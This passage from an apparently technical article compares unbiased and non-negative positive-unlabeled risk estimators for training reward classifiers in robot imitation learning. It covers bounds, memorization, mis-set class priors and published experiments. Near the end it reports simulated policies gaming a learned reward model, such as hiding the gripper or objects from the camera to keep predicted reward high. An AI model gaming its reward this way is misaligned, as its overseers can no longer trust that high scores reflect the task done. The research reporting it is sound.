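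The proof also works if each draw is a whole demonstration. If all 50 demonstrations have the same length, replacing one changes the expert average by at most 1/50, however correlated its frames are. The bound then holds with n_p = 50 and requires no estimate of ρ. Here is the bound for η = 0.5 and a million independent rollout states.

| True value a | 10 demonstrations | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
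| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.0000001 | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

Counting the rollouts as 5,000 episodes barely changes these values. With 50 demonstrations and a = 0.1, for example, the bound rises from 0.018 to 0.021.

The version printed by Kiryo and colleagues is far too optimistic for a small expert set because it replaces a with α, a lower limit on the average loss on failures. If η = 0.5 and the average loss on failures is 0.1, then a = 0.05. With 50 demonstrations, the bound is then 0.37, but the printed formula gives 0.02.

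The bound weakens as the classifier improves, because a good classifier has little loss on failures and a is therefore close to zero. The actual probability can be much lower than the bound. For example, if a classifier accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, and η = 0.5, then under the zero-one loss a is 0.025 and the rollout loss is 0.475. With 50 demonstrations, the term is negative only if the classifier accepts at least 48 of them, which happens 11% of the time, while the bound is 78%. With ten demonstrations, it must accept all ten, which happens 35% of the time, while the bound is 95%.

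Even if the classifier in this example happens to accept every demonstration, the term falls only to 0.475 − 0.5 = −0.025. nnPU then raises the estimate by at most 0.025, so the two estimators almost agree.

### Noise and memorization

The calculation applies only to fixed classifiers. *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016) points out that a trained network counts as fixed on held-out data but not on its own training data.

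With ten held-out demonstrations, a slightly negative term is weak evidence of a problem, since the bound allows a probability of up to 45% even when a is 0.1. A value of −0.3 on the 50 training demonstrations is much stronger evidence. For a fixed classifier with a = 0.02, the same inequality bounds the probability of such a value below 10⁻¹⁷, so the network must have adapted to those particular demonstrations.

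In *Revisiting Sample Selection Approach to Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labeled positives and 50,000 unlabeled images, about 20,000 of which were also positive. After 200 passes over the data with the unbiased estimator, the only unlabeled images that still scored high were copies of the labeled positives.

The non-negative estimator did much better but still got worse with long training. After 50 passes, most of the high-scoring unlabeled images were true positives. By pass 200, the high-scoring images included more negatives.

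### Reusing the same demonstrations

Sampling noise depends on the amount of data, whereas memorization also depends on the size of the network and how often training repeats the same examples. A large rollout buffer makes this repetition worse. Suppose there are 10,000 expert states and a million rollout states, and each training step uses 256 of each. One pass through the rollout states takes about 3,900 steps and uses each expert state 100 times. After ten passes, the network has trained on each rollout state ten times and each expert state 1,000 times.

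Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm divides both data sets into the same number of batches, so it uses every expert state once per pass. A batch with 256 rollout states then contains only two or three expert states, and each has about 100 times the weight it would have in a batch of 256 expert states. Over a full pass, the expert states influence the network about as strongly as before, so this does not reduce the pressure to memorize them.

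The number of training steps is a better measure of the network's exposure to the demonstrations than the number of passes through the buffer. If the buffer grows tenfold and the engineer still trains for one pass, the network takes ten times as many steps on the same 50 demonstrations.

A large network can memorize the demonstrations even when there are many rollouts. More rollouts could make memorization harder, because the network has to give low scores to more states that resemble the demonstrations. But in Kiryo and colleagues' digit experiment, the perceptron overfitted with the unbiased estimator despite having 599 unlabeled images, about half of them positive, for every labeled one. The robot laboratory has only 100 rollout states per expert state.

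### Few or many experts, small or large models

The two estimators differ only when the negative-class term is below zero, so the gap between them depends mainly on whether the model can push it there. (In the table, a small model is one that cannot single out the individual demonstrations.)

| | Small model | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Few experts | Nearly the same result. Both are inaccurate because the demonstrations are a small sample. | The largest difference. uPU memorizes the demonstrations, and nnPU limits the damage. |
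| Many experts | Practically the same result, and both are accurate if the model suits the task. | uPU can still collapse in long training. With early stopping and correct sampling, the two are close. |

Kiryo and colleagues' experiments cover three of the four cells. With 100 labeled digits, the estimators gave identical results for the linear model and clearly different results for the perceptron. With 1,000 labeled positives, which is a lot for a linear model but not for a 13-layer network, the deeper networks still overfitted under uPU.

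The evidence for the second half of the bottom right cell is the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. After selection by proxy accuracy, calibrated uPU and nnPU had accuracies within two percentage points of each other on all four image tests.

A reward classifier that takes camera images and learns from 50 demonstrations belongs in the top right cell. Using nnPU is worthwhile there, but it does not make up for having so few demonstrations.

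A lab can also move to the top left cell by using a smaller model, such as a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen, pretrained image network. The choice of estimator then matters less, though the features limit how accurate the classifier can be.

### Experiments with more unlabeled or more labeled data

Niu and colleagues ran benchmark tests with kernel classifiers, 25 labeled positives and η = 0.5, and found that the errors of PU learning fell as the unlabeled set grew. With these values, their bound, again up to a shared factor, falls from 0.52 with 10 unlabeled examples to 0.26 with 300, and more unlabeled examples cannot bring it below 0.20.

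The mirror-image method had only five labeled negatives, and its errors fluctuated without a clear trend as the unlabeled set grew. Niu and colleagues suggest that five negatives were too few to be informative on these harder data sets. A similar limit could apply to a robot learning from a handful of demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues trained a deep network with nnPU on CIFAR-10 using 1,000 labeled positives, and again with 7,000 more, changing nothing else. The test error was lower with the extra positives. This agrees with the theory for simpler models, in which the expert part of the bound drops from 0.025 to 0.009 at η = 0.4. Unlimited unlabeled images would have removed only the unlabeled part, which was 0.004.

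Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) used much smaller labeled sets in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*. Between 1% and 14% of the examples in their 14 data sets are positive, and they labeled 25%, 50% or 75% of these positives at random. Based on the sizes of these data sets, labeling 25% leaves about 3 to 57 labeled positives for training. The table gives the average AUC for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and for a five-layer neural network.

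| Positives labeled | uPU, trees | nnPU, trees | uPU, network | nnPU, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With trees, nnPU's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01 as the number of labeled positives grows, as expected from the comparison of few and many experts. But the standard deviations are between 0.03 and 0.05, so the trend is suggestive at best. Each newly labeled positive also leaves the unlabeled set, so raising the labeled share changes both sets at once.

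The neural network performed almost the same with each estimator, but its AUC was close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. Zavitsanos and Paliouras deliberately did not tune it, and results from a network that learned so little can't show which estimator suits large networks. The choice between PU and PN labeling mattered far more than the choice of estimator. When XGBoost treated all unlabeled examples as negatives, its AUC was only 0.59 with a quarter of the positives labeled and 0.63 with three quarters.

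More labeled positives can reduce accuracy if they are taken from the unlabeled set. Wang and colleagues varied the number of labeled positives on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and found that uncalibrated methods, including uPU and nnPU, consistently got worse as that number grew. Removing 10% of the positives from an unlabeled set with a class prior of 0.5 lowers the prior only to 0.47, but removing half of them lowers it to 0.33, so an assumed prior of 0.5 is further off. Calibration greatly improved the results.

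None of these experiments combines 50 labeled examples, a million unlabeled ones and a deep network. The closest is the experiment that trained a perceptron on digit images, but its 100 labeled images were separate examples, not frames from the same few recordings.

### Adding high-scoring rollouts to the expert set

If there are too few demonstrations, an obvious idea is to find more successes in the buffer. Xu and colleagues propose a method that, after each training pass, treats the highest-scoring unlabeled examples as positives from then on.

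The selected examples are not a random sample of successes, because the classifier already classifies them easily. The method therefore uses them only in the positive term, η · L_expert(+1), and leaves them out of the subtraction. Suppose successes have an average loss of 0.8 when labeled as failures, but the selected ones have a loss of 0.99. If the expert set consisted mostly of selected examples, using them in the subtraction too would make the negative-class term almost 0.1 too low at η = 0.5.

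With 1,000 labeled positives per dataset, the method had a lower test error than nnPU on CIFAR-10 and a clearly lower one on CIFAR-100 and newsgroup posts. It is sensitive to how many examples it adds. In a test on artificial data with 1,000 unlabeled points, about 440 of them positive, the 400 highest-scoring points included many negatives.

The danger of adding failures to the positives is greater in reward learning, because the policy is trained to reach states with high scores. Some of the highest-scoring rollouts may be failures that exploit a flaw in the classifier, and labeling them positive would reinforce that flaw. An operator can prevent this by watching the selected episodes before adding them. The confirmed successes are still the ones that are easy to classify, so they should not be used to estimate the risk estimator's subtracted term.

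## When the assumed class prior does not match the rollout buffer

Early in training the robot almost never lifts the banana, but later it may succeed most of the time, so the true share η of successes in the buffer could climb from 0 to 0.9 within one run. The training code uses a value for η at every step, and engineers usually set it to a constant. Xu and Denil acknowledge that η should rise as the policy improves, but keep it fixed. One baseline in *SafeMIL* (2025), which labels unsafe trajectories instead of good ones, trains with the unbiased estimator and also treats η as a hyperparameter. Most of the theory assumes that the learner knows the prior, as *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) points out, so it is little help here.

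Let η' be the class prior set in the code and η the share of successes in the rollout buffer. The two should match, but η lags behind the current policy's success rate. A policy that now succeeds 80% of the time may still be training with a buffer of mostly old failures, where η is only 0.3.

### The negative-class term with a wrong prior

If the code uses η' instead of η, the expected negative-class term becomes

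(1 − η) · E_failure[ℓ(g(s), −1)] + (η − η') · E_success[ℓ(g(s), −1)].

The first part is the true loss on failures, and the second is the error. The error is largest for good classifiers because they give successes high scores, and high scores would be badly wrong for failures.

Suppose the true prior is η = 0.3 and the assumed prior is η' = 0.5. A classifier has an average sigmoid loss of 0.1 on failures. On successes, its average loss is 0.1 under the correct label and 0.9 under the wrong one. The negative-class term should be 0.07, but its expected value is 0.07 − 0.18 = −0.11. Because the error comes from the assumed prior, the term stays negative as the data grow, whereas a term that is negative only by chance becomes positive. The true risk is 0.10, but the unbiased estimator gives −0.06 on average, and the non-negative estimator gives 0.05 with unlimited data.

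For a loss between 0 and 1, a wrong prior shifts either estimate by at most |η' − η| with unlimited data. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* derives a similar bound for several classes, also proportional to the error in the prior, and shows that a non-negative correction does not weaken it. The logistic loss has no upper limit, so the shift has no such bound under that loss.

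### The start of training

Suppose no rollout has succeeded yet, so η = 0, while η' = 0.5. A classifier that scores every expert state at +t and every rollout state at −t classifies them all correctly. With the logistic loss, its unbiased risk falls without limit as t grows. The same happens with a memorizing network, but this classifier may have learned exactly what a lift looks like.

As with decision trees, the condition is that some region contains too few rollouts for the assumed prior, but it now holds even with unlimited data. If experts and rollouts do not overlap, any η' above zero meets this condition. Training then keeps pushing expert and rollout scores apart, and the reward for every rollout shrinks toward zero, even for attempts that nearly grasp the banana.

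The non-negative estimator stops this, but has a different problem. The table uses the zero-one loss with η = 0 and η' = 0.5.

| States the classifier accepts | Failures accepted | Unbiased | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Demonstrations and half of the rollouts | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A risk cannot be negative, but the unbiased estimate of −0.5 still correctly ranks the first classifier ahead of the second. The non-negative estimator gives both the same value, so a network can accept half of the failures without increasing its estimated risk. The sigmoid loss gives nearly the same values when scores are far from zero.

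The training algorithm of Kiryo and colleagues pushes the network away from the correct classifier. With that classifier, the negative-class term is about −0.5 in every mini-batch, so at β = 0 each step raises the rollouts' scores and lowers the demonstrations' scores. This continues until the rollouts' average loss is about half the demonstrations' when both are labeled as failures.

With the logistic loss, this condition applies directly to the reward, because GAIL's reward for a state is the logistic loss for labeling that state a failure. The negative-class term therefore equals the average reward of the rollouts minus η' times that of the demonstrations. With η' = 0.5 and β = 0, the algorithm pushes the rollouts' average reward toward at least half the demonstrations' average, even though no rollout has lifted anything.

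Which rollouts receive this reward depends on the network's inductive bias. If all rollouts get the same score, the reward is constant and gives the policy no learning signal. If images with the gripper close to the banana score highest, the reward gives partial credit and probably helps. But if the highest scores go to rollouts where the arm casts a shadow like the one in the demonstrations, the policy learns to reproduce the shadow.

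The damage is partly self-limiting. As the policy produces more of the rewarded failures, the rollouts' average reward rises above half of the experts'. The negative-class term then turns positive, and ordinary training steps lower the rollouts' scores again. However, these steps lower the average without specifically targeting the failures.

Xu and Denil's lifting experiment is somewhat reassuring. With η' fixed at 0.5, their non-negative discriminator rejected nearly all held-out failures throughout training and accepted more rollouts as the policy improved. This may be because a few extreme scores can satisfy the condition under the logistic loss. For example, if the demonstrations score 5, one rollout state in ten scoring 25 is enough. The experiment shows that the network need not accept half of the failures, but it covers only one task, with heavy data augmentation.

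### Late in training

Once η has risen above η', the error in the expected negative-class term is positive. The true loss on failures is never negative, so the whole expected term stays at or above zero and the correction has nothing to do. For a fixed classifier and plenty of data, the two estimators then agree and are wrong by the same amount. (They can still differ in training if the network memorizes the demonstrations.)

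Du Plessis and colleagues worked out the effect of a wrong prior for the zero-one loss. If the true prior is η and the assumed prior is η', the estimator gives rejected successes a weight of 2η' − η and accepted failures a weight of 1 − η. When η' is less than half of η, the first weight is negative, so rejecting successes lowers the estimated risk. With η = 0.9 and η' = 0.4, a perfect classifier has an estimated risk of 0.5, while one that rejects everything has an estimated risk of 0.4.

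Scaling the two weights to add up to 1 gives what they call the effective class prior:

(2η' − η) / (1 + 2η' − 2η).

This effective prior is the share of successes for which the resulting classifier would be the right one. When η is large, the effective prior changes little with η'. For η = 0.9, assuming 0.8 gives an effective prior of 0.875. When η is small, the same error matters much more. For η = 0.2, assuming 0.1 gives an effective prior of zero, and rejecting every image minimizes the risk. If every image clearly shows whether the lift succeeded, any effective prior strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same perfect classifier. Within that range, the value affects only how ambiguous images are classified.

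The formula also has an awkward consequence for the popular choice η' = 0.5, for which the effective prior is 0.5 whatever the true share, as long as some rollouts fail. With a symmetric loss, the unbiased estimator is then

L_expert(+1) + L_rollout(−1) − 0.5.

Apart from the constant, this is PN learning with equal weights for demonstrations and rollouts. Training with the unbiased estimator, the sigmoid loss and η' = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to labeling every rollout a failure. With the non-negative estimator, only the correction distinguishes the method from PN learning.

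The logistic loss avoids this equivalence. If q(s) is the probability that a state s is a success, and η' is no larger than η, the lowest expected risk is at

D(s) = (η'/η) · q(s).

The table gives the reward for a certain success under this ideal classifier with η' = 0.5, and under GAIL's ideal discriminator. Both give zero reward for a certain failure.

| True share η | PU estimators, η' = 0.5 | GAIL |
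|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.79 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The PU reward for the same lift falls as the policy improves, and its advantage over GAIL disappears. The ranking stays the same even when η' is below half of η, but every output is then below 0.5. A laboratory that assigns a reward of 1 to outputs above 0.5 would therefore give no reward, whereas −log(1 − D(s)) would still favor successes. These results assume exact densities, which a network trained on 50 demonstrations will not match closely.

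### Wrong priors on four data sets

Kiryo and colleagues tested wrong priors only with the non-negative estimator. They multiplied the true prior by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and kept each resulting value fixed throughout training. They used the same networks, data sets and 10 random samplings as in their main experiments.

| Data set | True η | Range of η' | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.49 | 0.39–0.59 | The true prior was best, and too low hurt more than too high |
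| epsilon | 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 | 1.1 times the true prior was best, with 1.0 and 1.2 close behind |
| 20News | 0.44 | 0.35–0.53 | 1.1 times was best, then 1.0, then 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.32–0.48 | 1.2 times was best, and 1.0 and 1.1 were about equal |

Setting the prior slightly too high gave the lowest test risk on three of the four data sets. Kiryo and colleagues suggest this is because they used β = 0 throughout. A larger η' adds bias, but it also makes the non-negative estimator behave less like the unbiased one, which overfitted badly on all four data sets. The correction acts as soon as the rollouts' average loss falls below η' times the experts' average loss, so a larger η' makes it act earlier, when the network has memorized less.

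The effective class prior offers a second reason for the asymmetry. On MNIST, multiplying the prior by 0.8 lowers the effective prior from 0.49 to 0.37, while multiplying it by 1.2 raises it only to 0.57. However, this calculation ignores the correction, which matters most when η' is too high.

The tests cover much smaller errors than a robot laboratory would face. If 10% of the buffer is successes, a constant η' of 0.5 is five times the true prior, while the largest overestimate in the tests was 1.2 times the true prior. Kiryo and colleagues' results support rounding an uncertain estimate upward, but they do not justify using one constant for a whole run.

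### Varying η' on the lifting task

Xu and Denil varied η' over a wide range in full policy training with the non-negative estimator. After each policy converged, they measured the discriminator's average output on two held-out sets, one of expert demonstrations and one of known failures. The discriminator classified both sets as failures when η' was low and as successes when it was high. At η' = 0.5, it classified both sets correctly and the policy performed best.

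As η' approaches zero, the demonstrations lose all their weight, and the classifier with the lowest estimated risk rejects everything. At η' = 1, a classifier that accepts everything has an estimated risk of zero under the zero-one loss.

A second version of the test used a method in which a separate model predicts the reward and the discriminator only judges whether that prediction is reliable in a given state. States with known rewards are the positives, and η' is the assumed share of rollout states where the prediction can be trusted. Again, η' = 0.5 gave the smallest reward errors and the best policy.

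These results do not show that half of the buffer consisted of successes. For imitation from demonstrations, Xu and Denil chose η' = 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Their policies came close to the expert on walking and lifting but not on stacking, so the task with the weakest policy got the highest prior. They say the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, and they collected 200 demonstrations for stacking instead of 50. η' seems to work partly as a control on overfitting, much as in Kiryo and colleagues' tests.

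They also report that the discriminator accepted about half of the rollouts once the policy had converged, and regard this as a correct approximation of the prior. This is weak evidence, because training pushes the discriminator toward that share anyway. For example, if the discriminator gives the ideal output (η'/η) · q(s), its average over the buffer equals the assumed prior η', whatever the true prior η is.

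Choosing η' by running the whole experiment several times takes a lot of compute, but comparing estimated risks cannot replace those runs. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that the non-negative risk reaches its minimum of zero when η' = 1 and the classifier accepts everything. Including known failures in the held-out data prevents this, whereas using only positives and unlabeled examples does not. Xu and Denil's two held-out sets are a good model for the check. η' may be too low if the classifier rejects held-out demonstrations and too high if it accepts known failures.

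If the share of positives in the buffer drifts, an engineer could re-estimate η from the current buffer with a method like the one in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016). Another option is a classifier built to tolerate such changes, as in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* (2021).

### Labeled successes taken out of the buffer

Moving labeled successes out of the buffer creates a mismatch even if the engineer knows the original η exactly. If she moves a fraction c of the successes into the expert set, their share of the remaining buffer falls to

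η_rest = (1 − c)η / (1 − cη).

Wang and colleagues call this internal label shift, and show that it gives the unbiased estimator a bias of

(η_rest − η) · (E_success[ℓ(g(s), −1)] − E_failure[ℓ(g(s), −1)]).

The bias is negative for any classifier that scores successes higher than failures on average, and its magnitude grows as the classifier improves. The classifier from the first example had a negative-class loss of 0.9 on successes and 0.1 on failures, with η = 0.3 and a true risk of 0.10. If the engineer moves a third of the successes, η_rest is 0.22 and the expected risk estimate is 0.04. If she moves half of them, the expected estimate is about 0.001 and the expected negative-class term is −0.03, so the non-negative correction acts even though the classifier is good.

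This error is easy to repair, unlike a drifting prior, because the engineer knows how many states she moved. She can copy successes into the expert set and leave the originals in the buffer, instead of putting the labeled positives back during training as Wang and colleagues' calibration does. The two sets then share some examples, but Kiryo and colleagues note that neither estimator requires the sets to be independent of each other.

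The code should divide the pooled loss by n_p + n_u, not by n_u as in the last line of Wang and colleagues' derivation. The labeled positives must also keep their natural proportion in each mini-batch. If the code pools 256 expert states with 256 rollout states and η_rest = 0.22, successes make up 61% of the batch instead of 30%.

Whether to calibrate depends on where the expert set came from:

- An operator who records demonstrations separately takes nothing out of the buffer. This is the two-sample setting, and the ordinary formulas apply.
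- A reviewer who goes through stored rollouts and moves some successes into the expert set creates the shift. So does a laboratory with a log of past attempts that treats the marked successes as experts and only the unmarked rest as unlabeled. This is the one-sample setting, and it needs calibration.
- A laboratory that starts with recorded demonstrations and later adds good rollouts should put back only the rollouts.

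In the two-sample setting, calibrating by adding the expert states to the rollout buffer changes the class prior instead of restoring it. Adding 10,000 expert states to a million rollout states raises the share of positives only from 0.3 to 0.307. But early in training, when the buffer holds just 10,000 states and all of them are failures, the same addition raises the share from 0 to 0.5.

Calibration restores the buffer but does not make the expert set representative if a reviewer picks only the cleanest lifts. In tests with unevenly labeled positives, the reweighting in *PUe* raised the non-negative estimator's accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on MNIST, but only from 82.5% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10.

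## What experiments in reward learning show

In reward learning, a policy trains on the classifier's scores and then produces the next unlabeled data, so an estimator that does well on photographs may still fail on a robot. Xu and Denil tested this by comparing PN learning, the unbiased estimator and the non-negative estimator in the same reinforcement learning system. Two later methods, ORIL and DWBC, got good results using only the unbiased estimator, and their training procedures may explain why it did not collapse.

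### Three simulated tasks

Xu and Denil's easiest task is walker, in which a two-legged figure learns to walk forward. The other two, lifting and stacking, use the simulated arm from the banana example, whose tray also holds three colored blocks. Lifting is the banana task, and in stacking the arm has to put the red block on the blue one. The experts were policies that had already learned each task from its true reward, not people. Xu and Denil recorded 50 demonstrations for walker (50,000 states), 50 for lifting (20,000) and 200 for stacking (80,000).

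The policy takes exact measurements such as joint positions as input, rather than the camera images the discriminators use, so it does not also have to learn to process images. All methods use the same policy learner, and each result is an average over five runs. η stays fixed within each task, and β is 0 in all but one case.

For imitation, Xu and Denil compared four discriminators:

- GAIL without regularization
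- GAIL with data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, and dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training
- PUGAIL, which uses the unbiased estimator
- nn-PUGAIL, which uses the non-negative estimator

### Imitation from demonstrations

On the walker task, all four methods came close to the expert. On the lifting task, GAIL without regularization overfitted from the start, and its policy could not learn. nn-PUGAIL learned much faster than regularized GAIL, peaked higher and came close to the expert. On the stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps, or about 25,000 episodes. nn-PUGAIL's best policy was far better than GAIL's but did not match the expert.

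These results are good evidence that nnPU works better than PN learning. They are weaker evidence that the non-negative correction helps, because Xu and Denil's discussion of lifting and stacking compares nn-PUGAIL with GAIL, not with PUGAIL.

nn-PUGAIL also overfitted in the end. In the 2019 version of the paper, Xu and Denil wrote that it beat GAIL on lifting at convergence. In 2020 they claimed this only for peak performance, and added that nn-PUGAIL's policies tend to level off and then decline on both arm tasks. They suspect the cause is the changing data, since Kiryo and colleagues had tested nnPU on fixed data sets with the correct class prior. A laboratory that uses nnPU should therefore still save its policy at intervals and keep the best one.

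The clearest sign that nnPU limits memorization comes from the held-out lifting demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator gradually came to reject them, while nn-PUGAIL's discriminator classified all of them as successes throughout. nn-PUGAIL's discriminator also rejected nearly all held-out failures, so it was not simply accepting everything.

That discriminator accepted almost every frame of the held-out demonstrations, including those where the arm is still reaching for the banana. In these experiments, then, a "success" is any state typical of a successful attempt. This gives the policy some reward as the arm approaches the banana, but a high score does not prove that the arm has lifted anything.

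The 2019 version also proposes, without testing it, to use known failures in training. Let L_failure(+1) be their average loss when labeled as successes. The estimated risk is then

L_rollout(+1) + L_rollout(−1) − η · L_expert(−1) − (1 − η) · L_failure(+1).

With a symmetric loss, the two rollout terms always add up to 1, so the rollouts contribute nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary positive-negative (PN) learning with real failures. The proposal therefore makes sense only with a non-symmetric loss, such as the logistic loss.

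### Classifying where a reward model is reliable

Xu and Denil's second set of experiments uses their other method, in which a classifier predicts whether a reward model's estimate is reliable. The reward model's estimates can be far too high for unfamiliar states, and without the classifier, the policy learns to seek out those states. If the classifier's output is above 0.5, the policy gets the estimated reward; otherwise it gets zero. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy gains nothing by visiting a rejected state.

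The positives, which are the states with known rewards, include both clumsy and good behavior because Xu and Denil recorded them at every stage of an expert policy's training, from random movement to mastery. They again used 50, 50 and 200 trajectories.

| Method | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|
| PRL | The reward model's prediction |
| PRL-ensemble | The lowest prediction of several reward models |
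| PNRL | The prediction, if a PN classifier accepts the state |
| PURL | The prediction, if a classifier trained with uPU accepts the state |
| nn-PURL | The prediction, if a classifier trained with nnPU accepts the state |

On the walker task, all three methods that used a classifier did well. PRL soon stopped improving, and PRL-ensemble did better at first but then deteriorated, because all of its models were wrong about the same unfamiliar states.

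Lifting gives the most direct comparison of the two estimators. Policies trained with nn-PURL, which adds the non-negative correction, did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. PURL, which uses the unbiased estimator without the correction, did worse than nn-PURL and about as well as the three remaining methods, so it showed no clear gain over using no classifier at all.

Methods that perform similarly can make opposite errors in the reward. Xu and Denil found that PRL greatly overestimated the reward on lifting, while PNRL greatly underestimated it because its classifier had overfitted to the positives. A classifier trained with the unbiased estimator would also give too little reward if it collapsed, because it would reject the agent's states. This may have happened to PURL, but the published reward errors cover only PRL, PNRL and nn-PURL.

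On stacking, PNRL and nn-PURL improved equally at first. PNRL then stalled and got worse, while nn-PURL reached optimal performance. Stacking is the only case with a positive tolerance, β = 0.7, and η was also 0.7. Suppose all positives get the same output and all rollouts get one minus that output. With β = 0, the correction acts once the positives are above 0.56 and the rollouts below 0.44. With β = 0.7, it acts only once the positives are above 0.75 and the rollouts below 0.25, so the classifier can separate the two groups much further. Xu and Denil do not explain their choice of β.

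They also show how policies trained with PRL exploited its errors:

- On walker, the figure struck a walking pose without moving, and the reward model predicted a high reward.
- On lifting, the arm dropped the banana and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high.
- On stacking, the arm hid all the objects from the camera.

nn-PURL's predicted reward dropped to zero for the motionless walker, and it also dropped once the gripper left the view or the arm covered the objects. These are selected examples, and Xu and Denil set nn-PURL against PRL, which has no classifier. They show that a classifier can catch this kind of exploitation, but not that it takes nnPU to do so.

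### Different blocks in the demonstrations

In another test on lifting, Xu and Denil gave the discriminator an easy way to tell expert demonstrations from policy rollouts. The blocks irrelevant to the task were 5 cm cubes in the demonstrations but measured 4 × 4 × 8 cm during policy training. A person would barely notice the difference, but a network can use it to classify every image correctly.

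The test violates the assumption that the expert set is a random sample of all successes, because no demonstration contains the longer blocks. Both nnPU methods still beat their PN counterparts, and nn-PURL stayed close to optimal.

The correction explains part of this. The lifting experiments used η = 0.5 and β = 0. If the discriminator uses the blocks to give every expert the same output and every rollout 1 minus that output, the correction acts once the expert output is above 0.62 and the rollout output is below 0.38. Further separation then triggers steps in the opposite direction. GAIL has no such limit, so it can lower its loss by using the blocks alone.

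But the correction does not determine which rollouts get the higher scores. The good policies in this test suggest that the network mostly gave them to successful rollouts, perhaps because random cropping and color changes made the shape of the blocks a less reliable cue. The comparison included no unbiased method, so it is unknown whether PUGAIL or PURL would have used the blocks as a cue, as GAIL could.

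### Augmentation, dropout and the choice of η

All the discriminators except the unregularized GAIL trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 on randomly cropped, flipped and recolored images with added pixel noise. Every method had the same treatment, so the comparison between estimators is still fair. But Xu and Denil did not test nn-PUGAIL without these measures, and GAIL needed them to learn lifting at all. Their results therefore support adding nnPU to strong regularization, but don't show that nnPU can replace it.

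The discriminators also learned slowly. Their learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth of the reward model's, which probably delayed memorization under every estimator.

The choice of η is a more serious problem for the comparison. Xu and Denil searched for the best η on each task, whereas GAIL has no η to tune. They list the chosen values only for the two non-negative methods, so it is unclear whether they ran separate searches for PUGAIL and PURL. The best value may differ between the unbiased and non-negative estimators, because a higher η also makes the nnPU correction act earlier. An unsuitable η might therefore explain some of the gap between PURL and nn-PURL on lifting.

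### The unbiased estimator on stored data

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* introduced ORIL, which learns entirely from logged episodes, so the rollout buffer never changes during training. ORIL trains a reward model with the unbiased estimator, labels every stored state with the model's output, and then trains a policy on the labeled log.

The ORIL experiments covered four simulated-arm tasks with images as input and nine control tasks with joint angles and velocities as input. Each arm task had 8,000 logged episodes. One in 16 of the successful episodes, chosen at random, served as demonstrations, giving 161 to 298 per task. The demonstrations for the control tasks came from the best-scoring 20% of episodes and numbered 1 to 53 per task, usually fewer than ten.

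ORIL's η of 0.5 was not far off for the arm tasks. The paper gives a success rate of about 25%, but the numbers of demonstrations imply between 32% and 60% if one success in 16 became a demonstration. For the control tasks, η was much too high. If the best 20% of episodes count as successes and a tenth of them move to the expert set, successes make up about 18% of the remaining buffer. (These are shares of episodes. Shares of states are harder to define, because the opening frames of good and bad episodes look alike.)

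The table gives the average return on the arm tasks, where each episode has 400 steps and earns 1 point for every step on which the task is solved. "Flat" uses no reward model and assigns a reward of 1 to every expert state and 0 to every other state. "Constrained PN" adds a penalty when the model scores the first ten frames of demonstrations higher than those of other episodes.

| Task | Flat | PN | Constrained PN | uPU | True reward |
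|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 302 | 303 | 295 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 100 | 241 | 266 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 58 | 173 | 224 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 208 | 232 | 178 | 257 | 300 |

The unbiased estimator beat PN learning by 19 to 41 points on three tasks and tied with it on the fourth. With three runs per method, these leads are roughly three to five times the standard deviation between runs. On average, PN learning scored 237, the unbiased estimator 259 and the true reward 310, so the unbiased estimator closed about 30% of the gap between PN learning and the true reward. Constrained PN did about as well as the unbiased estimator on three tasks but much worse on stacking the banana.

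A reward model that had memorized every demonstration would produce the flat reward, so the flat reward shows how much return is lost when a reward model collapses completely. The loss is more than half of the return on insertion and slide but almost none on the box task, so a good policy on the box task is not evidence of a good reward model. ORIL outperforms the flat reward on the other three tasks, which shows that its unbiased reward model did not collapse completely.

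### More episodes and more demonstrations

ORIL improved clearly as the researchers added unlabeled episodes, and with 189 demonstrations of the insertion task it eventually reached the level of the expert. The policy trains on the same episodes as the reward model, so it can improve by seeing more of the task even if the reward model stays the same. The experiment therefore shows the value of a large buffer to the whole system but doesn't isolate its effect on the classifier, which makes the result consistent with the theory's prediction that a bigger buffer barely improves the classifier.

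The researchers also doubled the size of the logs for four control tasks by adding only poor episodes, without changing the demonstrations or η. This cut the share of successes from about 18% to 9%, so the assumed 50% was more than five times the actual share. The table compares ORIL with behavioral cloning, which here trains a policy to copy the recorded actions in all the data.

| Task | ORIL before | ORIL after | Cloning before | Cloning after |
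|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger turn | 406 | 446 | 250 | 200 |
| Fish swim | 518 | 448 | 458 | 349 |
| Humanoid run | 349 | 254 | 296 | 217 |
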